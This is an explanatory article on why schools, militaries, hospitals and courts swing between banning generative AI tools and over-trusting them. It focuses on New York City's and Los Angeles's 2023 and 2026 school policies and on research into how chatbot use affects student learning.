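# How institutions swing between banning AI tools and over-trusting them

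## What counts as a swing in AI policy

A swing is a change of policy from broad prohibition of AI tools to broad permission, or the reverse. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, schools, armed forces, hospitals and courts have had to decide whether their people may use it and similar tools, and some have made that decision several times. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, their chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by that May, and in September 2026 they barred students up to eighth grade from using generative AI in class, as Mills Rodrigo recounted in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). The US Space Force told its members in 2023 to keep government data out of such tools. Three years later, 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel had used the department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, according to an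 official quoted by Harper in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). It is puzzling that an institution would forbid a tool, urge everyone to use it and then perhaps forbid it again, when it could have adopted a narrower rule and adjusted it over time.

### The tools and how they fail

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, that produces text, images, audio or code in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Other AI systems look for patterns or make predictions, such as a program that flags a suspicious spot on a scan, and rules about generative AI often don't cover them. New York's restrictions on students apply only to generative AI, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, although people commonly call the policy an "AI ban".

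Generative AI sometimes presents false statements as fact. These errors are usually called hallucinations, which *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes as outputs "that seem plausible but are ultimately false". An invented court case, for example, comes with a name, a year and a page number, and reads just like a real one. Readers can't tell true statements from false ones by the output alone, so they have to check them against a source outside the tool.

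How often an AI tool hallucinates depends on the task and the wording of the prompt. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national hospital system, and its inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites research on AI-drafted clinical notes. The hallucination rate was 1.5 percent, and 44 percent of those errors might have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The drafts also omitted 3.5 percent of the sentences that carried relevant clinical information. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is nothing on the page to doubt. A low error rate is also a problem because a doctor who has read dozens of sound drafts in a row has less reason to read the next one closely.

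People also use generative AI without meaning to, through embedded AI, which means AI features inside a product they already have, such as a search engine or a word processor. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would drop or disable the AI components of more than 38 classroom programs it had previously allowed (NYC Mayor's Office, transcript of *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

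### Four kinds of ban

A ban is a rule that forbids a group of people from using an AI tool for their work or study, whether or not anyone can enforce it. The word covers at least four different measures.

A network block is a technical barrier on equipment that the institution controls. New York's 2023 ban, for example, covered the school district's devices and networks but had no effect on a phone with its own data connection.

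A conduct rule tells people what they may not do and relies on them to comply. The Space Force memo of September 2023 is an example. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that it prohibited using government data in web-based tools, though news reports called it a temporary ban on generative AI. Such a rule works only if all staff know what counts as government data and care enough to keep it out of those tools.

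A moratorium is a ban with a stated end or review date. New York's 2026 policy for the younger grades qualifies. It covers nearly 600,000 students for one school year, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), and a coalition of students, parents, educators and others must give the city a report recommending what should follow. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on the same day. The Space Force case is less clear. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, a spokesperson described the memo as a "temporary, strategic pause", with new guidance possibly coming within 30 days. But an intention to write guidance is weaker than an end date, because the ban stays in place if nobody writes the guidance.

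A ban on one AI supplier doesn't count as a swing against AI if the institution keeps adopting other suppliers' tools. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that federal codes define that risk in terms of an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and that many critics objected to using a rule meant for foreign threats. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one that September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the buyer or the seller sets the limits on use, and the Pentagon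 was adding rival companies' tools to GenAI.mil while the case was in court.

Most policies mix these measures. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) describes New York's 2026 rules, which combine a moratorium for younger grades, a ban on companion chatbots in every grade, a systemwide block on ChatGPT and Claude, and a conduct rule that stops teachers from grading with AI. Some high school classes, however, get supervised trials of five tools. Whether New York has "banned AI" therefore depends on who is using it and which tool they are using.

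### Rules that stop short of a ban

Institutions can also keep an approved-tool list, which names the tools they have reviewed and permit, usually for stated purposes. The Pentagon keeps one for unclassified work, and added an OpenAI product to it only after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A duty to verify allows the use of AI and makes the person who signs the work responsible for checking it. Courts have moved towards this rule since lawyers began filing fabricated citations. A middle policy permits some named uses, forbids others and provides a way to check the results, which is easy to leave out. A list of permitted and forbidden uses without such a check counts only as a longer conduct rule.

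Any of these rules can lead to "shadow AI", which is AI use that the institution has not approved or does not know about. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, warned in 2023 that the Space Force memo would lead people to use personal devices and accounts. He had a stake in the matter because he had developed Ask Sage, an AI platform that the memo affected, but the memo could have that effect whatever his motives were.

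### Over-trust by a person and by an organisation

Over-trust means relying on a tool more than its measured accuracy on the task warrants. Its opposite is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with that accuracy. For example, a doctor might reasonably let a chatbot tidy up a letter but not work out a dose.

Over-trust in an individual often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem it fails to flag, despite other evidence of the error. Officials at the Defense Department and NASA told GAO that some users lack the expertise to understand how a generative AI system reaches its results, and that users can feel falsely certain about those results.

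An organisation over-trusts an AI tool when it gives people the tool without the checks its error rate requires. VA OIG found that leaders at Veterans Affairs likened their general chat tools to search engines and left responsibility with the users, while a note-taking tool with much the same function had to undergo testing and monitoring. Over-trust can happen even if every clinician reads every draft carefully, because the hospital still would not know how many errors they were catching or whether one kind kept coming back. Training would not help much, because it would make clinicians better at reading drafts but still leave the organisation without a count of the errors.

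The definition depends on measured accuracy, but often nobody has measured the tool on the job people give it. In those cases, nobody can show that staff rely on the tool too much. Critics can fairly say instead that the institution permitted the reliance before it had any way to tell whether it was excessive.

### How the four institutions differ

The same chatbot carries different risks in a classroom and a courtroom, and different people answer for them.

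| Institution | Who decides | Who is harmed by an error | How soon the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | A mayor, chancellor, superintendent or board, for a whole district | Students | Slowly; a student who skipped the thinking may struggle only years later |
| Militaries | Department leaders and each service's technology chiefs, by order or memo | Personnel, civilians, anyone whom leaked data exposes | At once if an operation fails; perhaps never in public if it concerns secret data |
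| Hospitals | Health-system leaders choose the tool; clinicians decide what enters the record | Patients | From minutes to years, often with no trace back to the tool |
| Courts | Each court or judge, by rule or order | Clients and the opposing side | Often within weeks, once someone looks up the citation |

Courts can catch AI errors more easily than schools or hospitals because an opposing lawyer has a motive to check every citation and can do so in minutes. Nobody in a school has that job. A hospital's records and reporting systems could in principle reveal a pattern of errors, but only if someone notes that AI helped produce the document. When Veterans Affairs inspectors searched the department's patient-safety reports for any mention of AI, they found none, which could mean that the tools had caused no harm or that nobody had recorded the harm.

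Power is also more concentrated in some institutions than in others. A chancellor can reverse the rule for a whole city's schools in an afternoon. Because a judge's order binds only the lawyers in one courtroom, courts can disagree for years without any single dramatic reversal.

### Telling a swing from learning

Institutions should change their AI policies as they learn more about a technology this new, so not every reversal is a swing. A reversal counts as learning if it follows new evidence about the tool and keeps the safeguards that worked. It counts as a swing if it follows an incident, a change of leader or outside pressure, and discards those safeguards.

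A single false citation that reaches a judge proves that the tool can invent cases, but doesn't show how often it does. An incident counts as evidence under the test when someone investigates it and learns something about the tool's error rate or the check that failed. An institution that goes straight from the headline to a new rule is reacting to the embarrassment.

The two parts of the test can point in different directions, as they did in federal AI policy. The new administration rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on AI in January 2025, and that April the White House budget office replaced the guidance for implementing the order. The trigger was a change of leader. Yet according to GAO, the new guidance kept the requirement that agencies list their uses of AI every year, and it also required an impact assessment before they deploy any "high-impact" system. A good part of the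 old safeguards survived, at least on paper.

New York's 2026 moratorium is also a mixed case. Hidalgo says bluntly that parents forced it, and a council member at the announcement credited petitions and full inboxes. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. That is a reason for caution, but it isn't new evidence of harm. However, the city kept its data-privacy review of classroom software and its rule that teachers answer for the accuracy of what they produce. Mamdani called the policy finite "by design" and promised to evaluate it, although teachers who campaigned for the moratorium told Mills Rodrigo that it lacked metrics for judging the tools. Whether the episode counts as learning depends largely on what the city does with the coalition's report, due in April 2027.

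The test applies to how an institution reached its decision, not to whether the decision was right. An institution may keep a bad product away from children by banning it in a panic, or approve a bad product after a careful review.

### The limits of the record

The cases are few, conspicuous, and mostly American, and they date from 2022 to 2026. A district that wrote a modest rule in 2023 and revised it each summer would not make national news, and Mills Rodrigo notes that most US districts had shied away from banning AI. The cases can therefore help explain how swings happen, but they are a poor guide to how common swings are. They are an even poorer guide to countries where a national ministry sets one rule for every school, since such a system may be slower to impose a ban and slower to lift it.

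Much of the public information comes from press reports, surveys and the institutions' own announcements, and the announcements are one-sided. New York's announcement quotes more than a dozen supporters from outside the school system and no opponents. Officials' stated reasons for a reversal may also differ from their actual reasons.

Even simple counts of AI use are shaky. The 1.7 million users Harper reported for GenAI.mil included everyone who had ever used the platform. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) relayed a weekly count higher than that total, so at least one of the figures was out of date or the officials were counting different things. The Defense Department is exempt from the government's AI inventories. For eleven other agencies, GAO counted 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. But its auditors had earlier urged 15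 agencies to correct their inventories, and a clarified definition of research lowered the overall AI totals at two agencies between those years. None of these figures measures how often the tools were wrong or how often anyone checked.

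## The schools that banned, embraced and banned again

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in its schools in December 2022, weeks after its release, and New York City did the same in January 2023. Mills Rodrigo recounted that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed these two districts, the largest in the United States. Los Angeles and New York had eased their bans by the end of summer 2023, but on September 2, 2026, they both restricted AI again, a few hours apart.

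### The first blocks and the first reversal

New York's officials were worried about cheating. They added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that already included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube (Klein, 2023, *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*). ChatGPT was only about a month old, so nobody could have had much evidence about its use in classrooms. The city had no earlier policy to reverse, so the block wasn't a swing.

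The district changed course that May. David Banks, the chancellor, wrote in the education news outlet Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear" had made the district overlook what generative AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives. His team had watched teachers at a middle school in Queens use ChatGPT to plan lessons, debate the ethics of AI and research how accurate its answers were. Leigh Ann DeLyser, who runs a nonprofit that promotes computer science education, told Klein that seeing the tool work in one school had given the system's leaders confidence that they could support less technical teachers elsewhere.

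The Queens lessons provided a little new evidence. They showed that some keen teachers could use the tool well, but nobody had measured what their students learned. The block was the city's only safeguard, and Banks announced that schools should explore ChatGPT before the city had written any rules to replace the block. The district didn't answer when Klein asked whether it would still restrict the tool in some form. Although the change began with some evidence, the city still swung from banning the tool to encouraging its use. Los Angeles moved more slowly. Its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said in August 2023 that the district was looking into a more permissive policy.

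New York did plan to write rules, and in October 2023 it announced an AI Policy Lab that would work with national experts and roughly 15 other districts. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) lists the questions the lab would take up, including student privacy, AI in lesson planning and whether students could use ChatGPT for assignments. Keith Krueger, who heads an association of school technology officials, told Klein that AI was probably already in almost every product districts bought, and that districts needed to know what to ask vendors.

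### New York's years without citywide rules

The city published its first citywide guidance in March 2026, nearly two and a half years after it announced the lab. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said at a press conference that until then its schools had been "operating in the absence of central guidance" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026).

Meanwhile, AI kept entering schools, often inside software they had bought for other purposes. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, said at the same event that dozens of parents had complained to him the year before that their children were learning to read by talking into AI programs. He said that the school's parents, teachers and principal didn't want the software, and that a small faction in the education department was pushing it.

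The city also didn't know which AI products its schools were using. Leonie Haimson, a member of the department's AI working groups, wrote in December 2025 that officials had refused to give her group even the products' names, according to Gothamist. Officials said in March that they were compiling a list. A reporter at the September press conference pointed out that no list had existed earlier in the summer.

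Before a tool can be used with students in New York City's public schools, it has to pass the city's only review, called ERMA, which covers data privacy and security. ERMA does not cover bias or whether a product teaches anything, and the school system says it has yet to build the capacity to evaluate those.

Opposition grew during the same period. In the fall of 2025, months before the city published its guidance, teachers, students and parents formed the AI Moratorium Coalition, which wanted all classroom AI stopped for two years. Haimson's petition to the newly elected Mamdani, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked the city to sign no new contracts for AI products and to pause student-facing products already in use, including those embedded in curricula.

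### Los Angeles and "Ed"

Los Angeles lifted its block and also commissioned its own chatbot. According to a photo caption in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026), the district launched "Ed" on March 20, 2024, and billed it as a "learning acceleration" platform that would revolutionize education. The district had blocked ChatGPT only 15 months earlier.

The company that held the contract to build Ed later collapsed amid allegations that it had mishandled student data (Education Week, 2026). Because Ed failed on account of its supplier, the episode taught the district little about whether a chatbot helps students. It did show how exposed a district is when it hands student data and a flagship project to one outside company. A close review of the company's finances and data handling might have caught the problem, but an accuracy test would not have.

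By the 2025–26 school year Los Angeles had a fairly careful rule. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's responsible-use policy. Mills Rodrigo writes that the district had issued no specific rules on AI before September 2026, but the spokesperson's account is more detailed. Teachers decided whether their classes could use the tools, according to ABC7's *Will AI be banned in LAUSD classrooms?* (2026). The rule lacked a way to check results, and in September 2026 the district still listed as an open question how it would know whether AI was improving teaching and learning.

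### Why New York's March 2026 guidance did not hold

In guidance dated March 24, New York City Public Schools (2026) sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green, like a traffic light. Red uses were forbidden and included grading, counseling, monitoring behavior and writing accommodations for students with disabilities. Green uses included brainstorming, scheduling and first drafts of routine messages. Almost all student uses were yellow, which left the decision to each teacher.

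The guidance had respectable backing at first. The city had spent a year developing it with a task force and an advisory council, the president of the teachers' union supported guardrails in the announcement, and families and staff had 45 days to comment. Hidalgo, a civic technologist who has followed the policy closely, later wrote that the March guidelines "restricted nothing". The red list did impose some restrictions, but the claim is close to true where students are concerned.

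Parents mostly wanted to know whether their child would be using AI in class, and the guidance left that to the teacher. Critics also found their best argument in the guidance. Student Privacy Matters' *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* quotes Smitha Varghese Milich, a campaigner with the Alliance for Quality Education, who noted that the city admitted it still had to evaluate AI products for bias and harm to instruction. She argued that it should do so before recommending any of them for students. The city had no good answer, because it had not done the evaluation in the years when it had no rules.

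The guidance lasted about two months. Parents lined up at public forums to attack it. On May 26 the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the city had "missed the mark", Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) reported. He called AI the "most invasive technology that we've seen", according to Chalkbeat's newsletter. In June, 29 of the 51 city council members wrote to the mayor that the guidance had not done enough to engage parents and teachers or to protect student data, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). The signers ranged from democratic socialists to a Republican from Queens, a syndicated story on ArcaMax reported. In July Samuels asked schools to stop buying software until the final rules were ready, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026).

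### What New York adopted in September

The moratorium covers about two-thirds of the city's students, from the program for two-year-olds through eighth grade. High schools can apply to join one of five pilots, with at most five classes per school and 50,000 students across the city, according to the NYC Mayor's Office. No student may take part in more than one. New York City Public Schools gives these weekly amounts for each student:

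| Pilot | What students do | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and using evidence in English classes | 15 minutes |
| Edia | Step-by-step math practice, in class only | 20 minutes |
| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice on texts or videos the teacher picks | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Playlab | Assignment-specific AI apps, whose output students check for bias | 45 minutes, with two assignments a term |
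| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One class period |

Mamdani said that none of the five was a chatbot and that the city was not bringing in "ChatGPT, Claude or anything similar". That description doesn't fit Playlab well. According to *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), a Vital City essay by a researcher who has studied learning technology at Harvard and MIT, Playlab lets students interact directly with chatbots that run on models such as Claude and Gemini, with more data protection than the commercial versions offer. A student whose school blocks Claude might therefore still use a Claude model in a Playlab lesson.

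At one press conference, Mamdani put the number of older products that would lose their AI features at both "more than 30" and "close to 40." They include the reading tutor Amira and products from the textbook publisher HMH. A school that can't switch off a product's AI has to give up the whole product. When a reporter asked whether this applied to Google's Gemini, which is built into many students' laptops, the mayor's adviser talked only about Amira and HMH. Days before classes began, the city had still not said which tools were affected, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

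The city reversed its traffic-light guidance only for children, and staff kept nearly all of their permissions. Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and handle administrative work, and Samuels said that the guidance for them "hasn't changed" since March. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* states this contrast in its title.

Mamdani and Samuels were in charge for both the March and September policies, so a change of leadership can't explain the turn. The Vital City essay argues that the science of AI and education didn't change in those six months and that no newsworthy event in the city's schools forced the issue, but that "the vibe shifted". When asked how the city had got from one policy to the other, Mamdani credited the chancellor and the views of parents, students and educators.

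Public pressure triggered the city's change of course, but the city kept its main safeguards, so the change counts only partly as learning. The campaigners did give the city real information about what its own software was doing in classrooms, which it had failed to find out for itself.

It is unclear how much more the city will learn from the year. Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one", but the policy page says only that the city is developing "a limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. The Vital City essay suggests what a useful plan would contain. Researchers could check whether students really use Quill for 15 minutes a week, compare reading scores with those in similar classes that don't use it, and compare essays from 2023 with essays on the same assignment from 2027. None of that would help much with the younger grades, because almost every class up to eighth grade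 is under the same moratorium and the city has few classes using AI to compare with the rest.

### The surprise in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles ban grew out of a campaign against screens. In April 2026 the school board voted 6–0, with one recusal, to have the district write screen time limits for each grade, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* (2026). The board approved the limits in June. On September 2, a new board committee on generative AI met for the first time to review the rule for students aged 13 and over.

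The rule no longer applied. Blume reports that senior administrators told the committee they had already cut off generative AI for every student on district devices. They acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote. Software now blocked the tools on all student laptops and tablets, according to The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). Kelly Gonez, a board member, said she had thought "last year's policy" was still in force. Her colleague Nick Melvoin didn't object to the ban but was uneasy that it "didn't really come from the board". Parents who came to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches on the spot.

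Of all the policy changes in the two cities, this one is the hardest to describe as learning. Officials pointed to no new evidence about AI. They tied the ban to a vote about screen time, although an hour of video and an hour with a chatbot raise different questions. They also set aside the safeguards the district had built since its first ban, including the age limit, the required lessons and the approved-tool list for students. Ed's collapse would have been a better reason for caution, but it would have justified stricter vetting of suppliers more than a ban on every tool.

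Administrators told the board that the ban would last "until further notice", but the district's spokesperson told K-12 Dive that it was for the 2026–27 school year. The ban is a moratorium only if the spokesperson's version is right. The committee is due to send the board its recommendations by the end of the school year, so the district should reconsider the ban by then. Teachers in Los Angeles can still use AI on district devices.

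### The case against the bans, and the case that they are too weak

Jean-Claude Brizard, who used to run the schools in Chicago and Rochester, said New York's policy felt like a "knee-jerk reaction" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Banks had used nearly the same words about the 2023 block. Brizard now leads Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology and equity. His main objection was that children from better-off families will learn to use AI at home, while poor children will fall behind because school was their chance to learn it. He spoke before the city had released all the details.

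The objection is serious, but it applies more strongly to some bans than others. Much of the software New York is switching off teaches reading or other subjects, and a seven-year-old who practices reading aloud to Amira isn't learning how to use AI. If the tutor works, a poor child might lose good reading practice, but not training in AI. The objection also depends on the unproven assumption that children who start using AI before high school keep an advantage over those who start at 14. It is stronger in Los Angeles, where the ban covers 17-year-olds who will soon look for jobs and may have no computer at home.

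Campaigners in New York complained that the rules were too weak. Kelly Clancy, a parent who founded a group that urges caution about AI in schools, had credited parents' pressure for the policy, as Hidalgo noted, but she told Klein that it did not significantly change conditions for children. She said the screen-time limits above second grade are only "easily ignored recommendations" and that the pilots turn high school students into "guinea pigs" before the city has a framework for them. She is right that the limits are recommendations, since the policy page uses the word "recommend". When reporters asked how the city would enforce the AI rules, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow them.

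Keri Rodrigues, who leads a national parents' organisation, told Klein that the city had promised parents a say and then presented them with a finished policy. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher who had campaigned for the moratorium, wanted it to cover high schools too. She told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers are especially vulnerable because people use chatbots as free therapy. New York's ban on companion chatbots in every grade partly addresses that concern, at least during the school day.

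Several people took positions in between. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, told Education Week (2026) that there was a good argument for turning off the most problematic student-facing AI. She would rather have schools or communities decide than a whole district the size of New York or Los Angeles, and she hoped a moratorium would give people time to work out what a safe product looks like. The Vital City author accepts the limits for the youngest children but wants every older high school student to spend serious time with a leading AI model under a teacher's guidance.

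Members of the group that will advise New York on what comes next also have these disagreements. They include Robert Carroll, a state legislator who introduced a bill similar to the moratorium, and Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC, who wants high school students to have more than an hour a week. Both praised the September policy, so their support is a poor guide to what they will recommend in April.

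### Other districts and the states

The two cities acted in a year when many politicians were turning against screens in schools. More than a dozen states considered bills to restrict them, and seven passed laws on school-issued devices and digital tools, according to an EdWeek Market Brief count that Klein cites. The seven include both Republican and Democratic states. The count covers devices as well as AI, so fewer than seven states may have restricted AI.

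Utah's legislature barred schools from using AI to grade students' work or to make high-stakes decisions about their learning, and it set substantial limits on screen time, especially in the early grades. New York City has nearly the same rules about grading and decisions, but they are a policy that the chancellor can rewrite, while undoing Utah's would take another vote of the legislature. That makes a sudden reversal less likely in Utah, but it will also take longer to fix the rules if they turn out to be wrong.

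The federal government has given schools mixed guidance. President Trump signed an order in 2025 calling for more AI throughout K-12 education, and in May 2026 his surgeon general's office recommended that schools limit screen time. In August the Department of Education warned districts not to confuse educational technology with consumer technology, but it let districts make their own decisions about devices, according to K-12 Dive.

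Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported that candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium. But Gwinnett County, Georgia, still runs schools that teach about AI in every grade.

By November, Los Angeles was already dealing with consequences of its ban. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that Google said it would let schools use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and that the district was reviewing this condition. A week later, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (Yu, 2026) reported that the district, which had blocked AI tools two and a half months earlier, would survey parents, students and staff to help it decide how schools should use AI.

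## Why officials ban first, and when a ban is justified

Officials in both cities restricted AI first and looked for evidence afterwards. That order makes sense for the person who has to decide, though it may look careless. Reporters will ask who approved a chatbot if it gives a child dangerous advice, but hardly anyone will thank the chancellor if it saves every teacher ten minutes a day.

### Blame and credit

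Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), he added that people also pay more attention to negative information than to positive.

A simple inequality captures how this applies to an AI tool. The official bans it if

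*p × B > C*

where *p* is the chance of a publicized incident, *B* is the blame the official would take for it, and *C* is the credit the official would get for the tool's benefits. Suppose an official sees a one-in-ten chance of an embarrassing story this year and thinks it would hurt 20 times as much as the credit would help. If *C* is 1, then *p × B* is 2, and the official bans the tool even though nine times out of ten there would have been no story.

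In this calculation, what happens to students matters only if it brings the official credit or bad publicity. A cheating scandal can reach the newspapers within weeks, but a slow decline in what students know may not show until the official has left. The same official could therefore ban a useful tool because it made headlines, yet allow a harmful one whose effects went unreported.

The decision can change when officials start to expect blame for falling behind. If *L* is that blame, the official bans the tool only if *p × B > C + L*. In the example, an *L* of 1.5 is enough to make the official adopt the tool, although it is no safer than before. *B* may also shrink once neighboring districts use the tool, because the official can point to them if something goes wrong. Weaver's list of blame-avoiding strategies includes "jumping on the bandwagon", which fits an official who drops a ban because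 everyone else has.

New York's first reversal fits this pattern, since its chancellor said students would need AI in their working lives. Its second also fits, since parents' petitions gave officials more to lose by allowing the tools. But the inequality can explain almost any reversal afterwards if we suppose that *B* or *L* changed. It would be more persuasive if someone measured the pressure on officials beforehand and used that to predict what they would do. Also, Weaver was writing about politicians, while many of the people who ban AI tools are appointed administrators or officers who answer to a superior.

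Officials may also overestimate how much blame will hurt them. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) ran survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. But both groups of executives faced a crisis, and an official who avoids one altogether may still do better than one who accepts blame for it.

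### Missing information, leaked data and cheap bans

Officials also ban first because they lack information about a new tool, as New York's officials did in January 2023. Good evidence about a new technology can take decades. The Vital City essay notes that Google dates from 1998, but the first peer-reviewed research on effective ways to teach children to sort truth from fiction online came out in 2019.

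Officials need much less evidence to worry about leaked data. A teacher can correct a chatbot's wrong answer the next day, but nobody can reliably retrieve a student's medical record after an employee has pasted it into an outside company's system. A rule against entering sensitive data is therefore reasonable from the first day, and the Space Force pause was largely a rule of this kind. Concern about leaks is no reason to forbid a teacher from asking a chatbot for ten practice questions on fractions.

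Announcing a ban also takes little money or effort. To test ChatGPT instead of blocking it, New York would have needed classes that used it, similar classes that didn't, an exam that students took without AI, and people to grade the exam. The school system would have paid for all of this from its own budget. A ban mostly hurts the teachers and students who lose a useful tool, and their loss doesn't appear in any budget.

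### What waiting can buy

A ban that an official announces out of fear may still be right. The best argument for such a ban comes from economics. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be very harmful. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so society learns by waiting.

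In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an industry should adopt the technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is the product of the probability that the technology is harmful, the rate at which the harm would come to light, the probability that the industry couldn't go back, and the size of the loss if it couldn't. Adoption should start slowly and speed up as harm comes to seem less likely. If regulators can't write a separate rule for every industry, it may help to prohibit the technology where it could do most harm until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman give ChatGPT in secondary schools as an example of a use that may be impossible to undo.

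Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected that Acemoglu and Lensman's argument depends on where the evidence comes from. They assumed that society would learn about the harm at the same rate no matter how many industries used the technology. If harms come to light only through use, society learns nothing about them by waiting.

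An example loosely based on Gans's model shows why it matters whether a school can drop a tool later. Suppose a tool brings a school a benefit of 1 a year, but there is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful and does damage of 3 a year. The first year has an expected value of 1 − (0.4 × 3), or −0.2, so a school that looked only one year ahead would refuse. But if a year of use reveals whether the tool is harmful, and the school can drop it if it is, there is a 60 percent chance of a further benefit of 1 in the second year. That is worth 0.54 today if the school discounts next year's benefits by a tenth, so the trial is worth 0.34 overall and the school should run it. If the school can't drop the tool, the second year has the same negative expected value as the first, and the school should refuse.

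Schools fall somewhere between these two cases. A district can switch off software overnight, and it can pay for extra teaching, but it can't give students back a year in which they didn't learn algebra. Using a tool also doesn't reveal harm as reliably as the example assumes. If a district gave every student a chatbot, homework grades would probably rise whether or not students were learning. The district would discover a loss in learning only if it tested students without the chatbot.

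### What happens to learning

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran such a test at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023 (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty math classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

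Only the practice period differed between classes. One group had just their notes and textbook. A second group also had a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third group had a tutoring version of the chatbot, with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Those instructions also included the correct solutions and students' common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
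|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Tutor with guardrails | 127 percent higher | No detectable difference |

Students with only a textbook averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam, and those with the plain chatbot scored about 5 points lower. The tutor's guardrails prevented that loss, but students who used it didn't learn more than those with only a textbook. Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

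The plain chatbot was also often wrong. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Today's models are far better at high school math, but that probably doesn't remove the harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students lost ground mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch, and students can rely on a chatbot even more if it is always right.

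The experiment covered one school and one subject, and students took each exam minutes after practicing. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 students in a Chinese county to compare students who had started using AI on their own with students who never did. Six months after starting, the users' homework scores were up 18 percent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were down 20 percent. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24 and 18 percent, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

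These effects are very large. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* puts the fall in monthly exam scores at 1.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread, while a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31. Part of the gap arises because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread and makes the effect look larger. By the more usual measure, their effect is about half as large. Students also chose when to start using AI, so something else may have caused both their AI use and their lower scores. For example, a child whose parents had left to work in another province might have turned to a chatbot and done worse at school for the same reason. The World Bank's author thinks this explains little of the loss, but the direction of the result is still more convincing than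 its exact size.

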